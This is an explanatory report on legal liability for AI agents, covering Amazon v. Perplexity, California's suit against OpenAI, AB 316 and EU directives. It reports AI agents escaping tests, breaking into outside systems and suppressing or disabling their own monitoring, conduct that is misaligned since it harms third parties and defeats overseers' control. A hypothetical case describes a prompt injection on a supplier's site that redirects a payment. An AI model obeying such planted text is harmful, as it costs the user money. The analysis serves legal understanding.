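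The new majorities can investigate without Trump's agreement. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Committees could demand the unpublished framework for reviewing models, the evidence behind the June directive and the companies' internal records of the break-ins. The Super Intelligence Force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around 1 February, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

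## Courts and older laws applied to agents

Congress has not passed a law on AI agents, so courts are deciding disputes about them under much older rules. In August 2026, an appeals court applied a 1984 hacking statute to a shopping agent. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. A private person who loses money because of an agent mostly has to rely on contract, negligence and product law.

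### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Amazon repeated this after the launch, but the Assistant still shopped there. Perplexity also chose not to have Comet send a short identifying text that would have let Amazon detect when an agent was active and block it.

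Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed and temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store. The appeals court suspended that order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

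On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) depended on the meaning of "access". The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Supreme Court had already defined access as entering a computer system, and the CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the user enters Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. He added that courts should read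 an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent within Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Facebook users had agreed to the messages, much as Comet users agree to the shopping. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. This distinction is weak, but McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, considers the new ruling a better precedent than the order it replaced.

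The ruling is narrow. The court was predicting who would win on the evidence so far, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (for a civil wrong such as negligence) and whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be the one gaining access. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, warns that agents face more legal risk if they do not use the user's computer as a relay. The legal result therefore depends partly on where the software runs, even though a click affects a shop in the same way whether it comes from a customer's laptop or a data centre.

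Amazon can still set terms of service for its own users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for those users if Perplexity is not responsible. Amazon could in theory sue them, but few retailers would want to sue their own customers. *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

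The ruling would not protect OpenAI in the same way if Hugging Face sued, because OpenAI ran those agents itself, with no customer involved. On Smith's reasoning, OpenAI would probably be the one using the tool. But the statute is aimed at deliberate intruders and is a poor fit for a company that loses control of its software. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI accessed its servers intentionally, and OpenAI could reply that it had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

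### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. The state alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

The state's case extends well beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint cites a June 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used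 internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The first of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. This may be the state's strongest argument, because a claim about current practice is easier to disprove than a promise about a model's future behaviour, and OpenAI had no AI system supervising the agents' actions during the July test.

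The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim looks harder to establish, because the known victims are a limited number of organisations and much of the case depends on harm that could have happened to everyone else. OpenAI can also reply that it has to test for hacking ability to find out whether a model is dangerous. The state would answer that OpenAI could have run the same test with better containment and monitoring.

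Neither claim requires the deaths or billion dollars of damage that limit incident reporting under SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order requiring monitoring and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation.

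The penalty applies separately to each defendant, and the complaint names two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court found 80 violations by each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person misled as a violation. Either way, the court order would matter more than the fine. OpenAI has already introduced much of the monitoring voluntarily, and the order would stop it from dropping those measures later.

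OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also cited the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Break-ins at other companies do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

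Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a case under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current models (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other work (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Even if a judge accepts that as a qualifying loss, barring five companies from advancing beyond their current models is a much bigger step than ordering one company to monitor its tests.

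In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a case that began over harm from ChatGPT. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a company sued in California over harm caused by its AI agent cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law, AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers model makers, companies that build agents and the people who use them.

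The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition does not by itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff must still prove the case, usually by showing a lack of ordinary care. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much of the fault belongs to others.

A company can no longer argue that the AI acted alone, but it could revive part of that argument through the foreseeability defence, by claiming that nobody could have expected an AI to do such a thing. That claim will be less convincing after 2026, because companies have published so many accounts of agents escaping tests and working around restrictions.

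The common law also has rules for people who act on behalf of others. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a principal is bound by what an agent does with actual authority, granted expressly or by implication. The principal can also be bound by apparent authority, when its own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. An employer can be liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work.

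The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, allows software to form a binding contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A company whose agent books a non-refundable flight would therefore probably have to pay for the ticket.

These rules fit AI agents only by analogy. An employer's liability normally starts with a wrong committed by an employee, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. Treating the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did, places liability more directly on the person or company using it. The choice of approach could matter when an agent reaches its goal by unauthorised means, because an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting outside the job. A company that made this argument about its AI agent would come close to the defence that AB316 bars, though courts have yet to decide how far that bar extends.

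### Two EU directives

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for certain harms caused by a defect. The directive covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to the year's incidents.

Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels researcher who questioned the AI Office's power over unreleased models, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. This argument makes sense when a thief takes a prototype from a warehouse, but it is harder to apply to a model that gets out by itself. Gori asks whether it is enough for a company to say it did not want the model to escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent that. Examining the precautions seems better, because otherwise a company with poor containment could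 use the escape as its excuse. But it would mean judging whether the company was careless, which the law was designed to avoid.

The directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for harms such as injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. Neither Hugging Face nor a consumer who lost only money could use it. Their claims would depend on national law, which usually requires the claimant to prove fault or a breach of contract.

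The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in September 2022 to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, but they apply only to the claims it covers.

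### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose Ana owns a bakery in Sacramento and hires a bookkeeping firm to pay her bills. The firm has built a computer-use agent on a large AI developer's model. Ben, an employee of the firm, tells the agent to pay a flour supplier's invoice for $20,000. An attacker has planted a line on the supplier's website saying the supplier has changed banks. The agent sends Ana's money to the attacker's account, and the bank cannot recover it.

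The attacker is liable, but Ana is unlikely to find them. The table shows what she would have to prove against the others under California law.

| Defendant | What Ana must prove | Best remaining defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, the user | He failed to take ordinary care, for example by approving the payment without checking the new bank details, and this caused the loss | He gave a normal instruction and the software showed him nothing suspicious |
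| The bookkeeping firm | It broke its contract to pay the supplier, or it or Ben was careless | The contract limits its liability, or Ana was partly at fault |
| The model maker | The model had a defect, or the maker was careless or failed to give a proper warning, and this caused the loss | The firm ignored the maker's instructions, and the loss is purely financial |

Ana may recover little from Ben, since he may not have $20,000. His conduct still matters because the firm is responsible for his carelessness at work. If Ben was careful, Ana can base her claim on the firm's own design choices.

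The firm is Ana's best target. It paid a thief instead of the supplier it had agreed to pay, and under AB 316 it can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense. She could argue that the firm was careless because any sensible firm would require a person to approve payments to a new account. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists similar precautions, such as transaction caps and approval before certain actions. The firm could hardly call the attack unforeseeable, since OpenAI published figures in January 2025 on how often web pages misled its agent.

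Much would depend on Ana's contract with the firm. Mayer Brown notes that a standard clause limiting liability may already cover an agent's unauthorised transactions. A clause capping damages at three months' fees could leave Ana with most of the loss even if she won.

The model maker is the hardest party for Ana to hold liable. She has no contract with it, so she would probably claim defective design and failure to warn. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both claims, though that case is not about an agent. California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides have a special relationship. Strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, does not normally cover such losses either.

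Ana would also have to show that the model, not the software around it, was to blame. Anthropic's browser tests showed that such software can block attacks that would fool the model alone. If the model maker had offered this protection and the firm had left it out, the maker would have a good defense. Yet the maker is the company that could make every agent built on its model harder to mislead. The law would put most of the cost on the firm, which could pass some of it to the maker only if their contract allowed it.

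### Is liability enough?

Ana's case shows why someone might prefer liability to rules made in advance. No legislature had to predict or define her agent. The firm knows its own software better than a regulator would, and if it has to pay for bad transfers, it has a reason to add an approval step. Liability also covers everyday harms that company safety frameworks and SB 53 leave out. For a moderate loss with a known defendant and a clear contract, liability may work better than a detailed rule on agents.

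Liability works much less well when victims cannot find out who harmed them. RubyGems could not have sued OpenAI over the flood of packages in May, because nobody outside OpenAI linked the packages to the company until September. Evidence of what an agent did and why is usually in its developer's logs. A court can order a company to hand over records, but only if the records exist and someone has already identified the company and sued. Rules that require companies to keep logs and report incidents would therefore make lawsuits more effective.

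Courts are also slow. The Ninth Circuit ruled nine months after Amazon sued, and it decided only whether to restrict the Assistant before a trial. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in, and a final judgment could take years. The prospect of a lawsuit can make companies more careful before a court rules, but it did not lead OpenAI to monitor its July test, even though AB 316 had been in force for six months.

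Lawsuits also have trouble dealing with very small and very large harms. If an agent wrongly charges a million people $10 each, hardly any will sue alone, though a class action or an attorney general could act for them. If the harm is very large, a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets and insurance. Anthropic warned in a securities filing on 10 November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Public Citizen complaint quoted by Athrappully. A company that could not pay for a disaster has too little financial reason to prevent it, and money cannot compensate people who have died. This is the strongest argument for setting some safety requirements in advance.

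A company might present its published safety framework as evidence that it took reasonable care. Courts generally treat common industry practice as relevant but not decisive, since a whole industry can be careless. A framework also helps only with the dangers it covers, which are mostly catastrophes, so following one would be very weak evidence that the model maker took enough care to protect Ana's $20,000.

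A safety framework can also be used against the company that wrote it. OpenAI had warned of such an escape in its framework, which makes it difficult to call the one in July unforeseeable. The Lines complaint also includes a claim for "negligent undertaking", which applies when someone takes on the task of protecting others and does it carelessly. An outsider such as Hugging Face might base a similar claim on a safety framework. It would usually have to prove either that it relied on OpenAI's promise or that OpenAI's effort had increased the danger, both of which would be difficult.

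A clear safety law would give courts a firmer standard than a framework that the defendant wrote. In California, breaking a law meant to prevent a particular kind of harm can create a presumption of negligence. If the state required human approval before an agent paid a new account, Ana could point to the missing approval, and the firm would have to justify not getting it.
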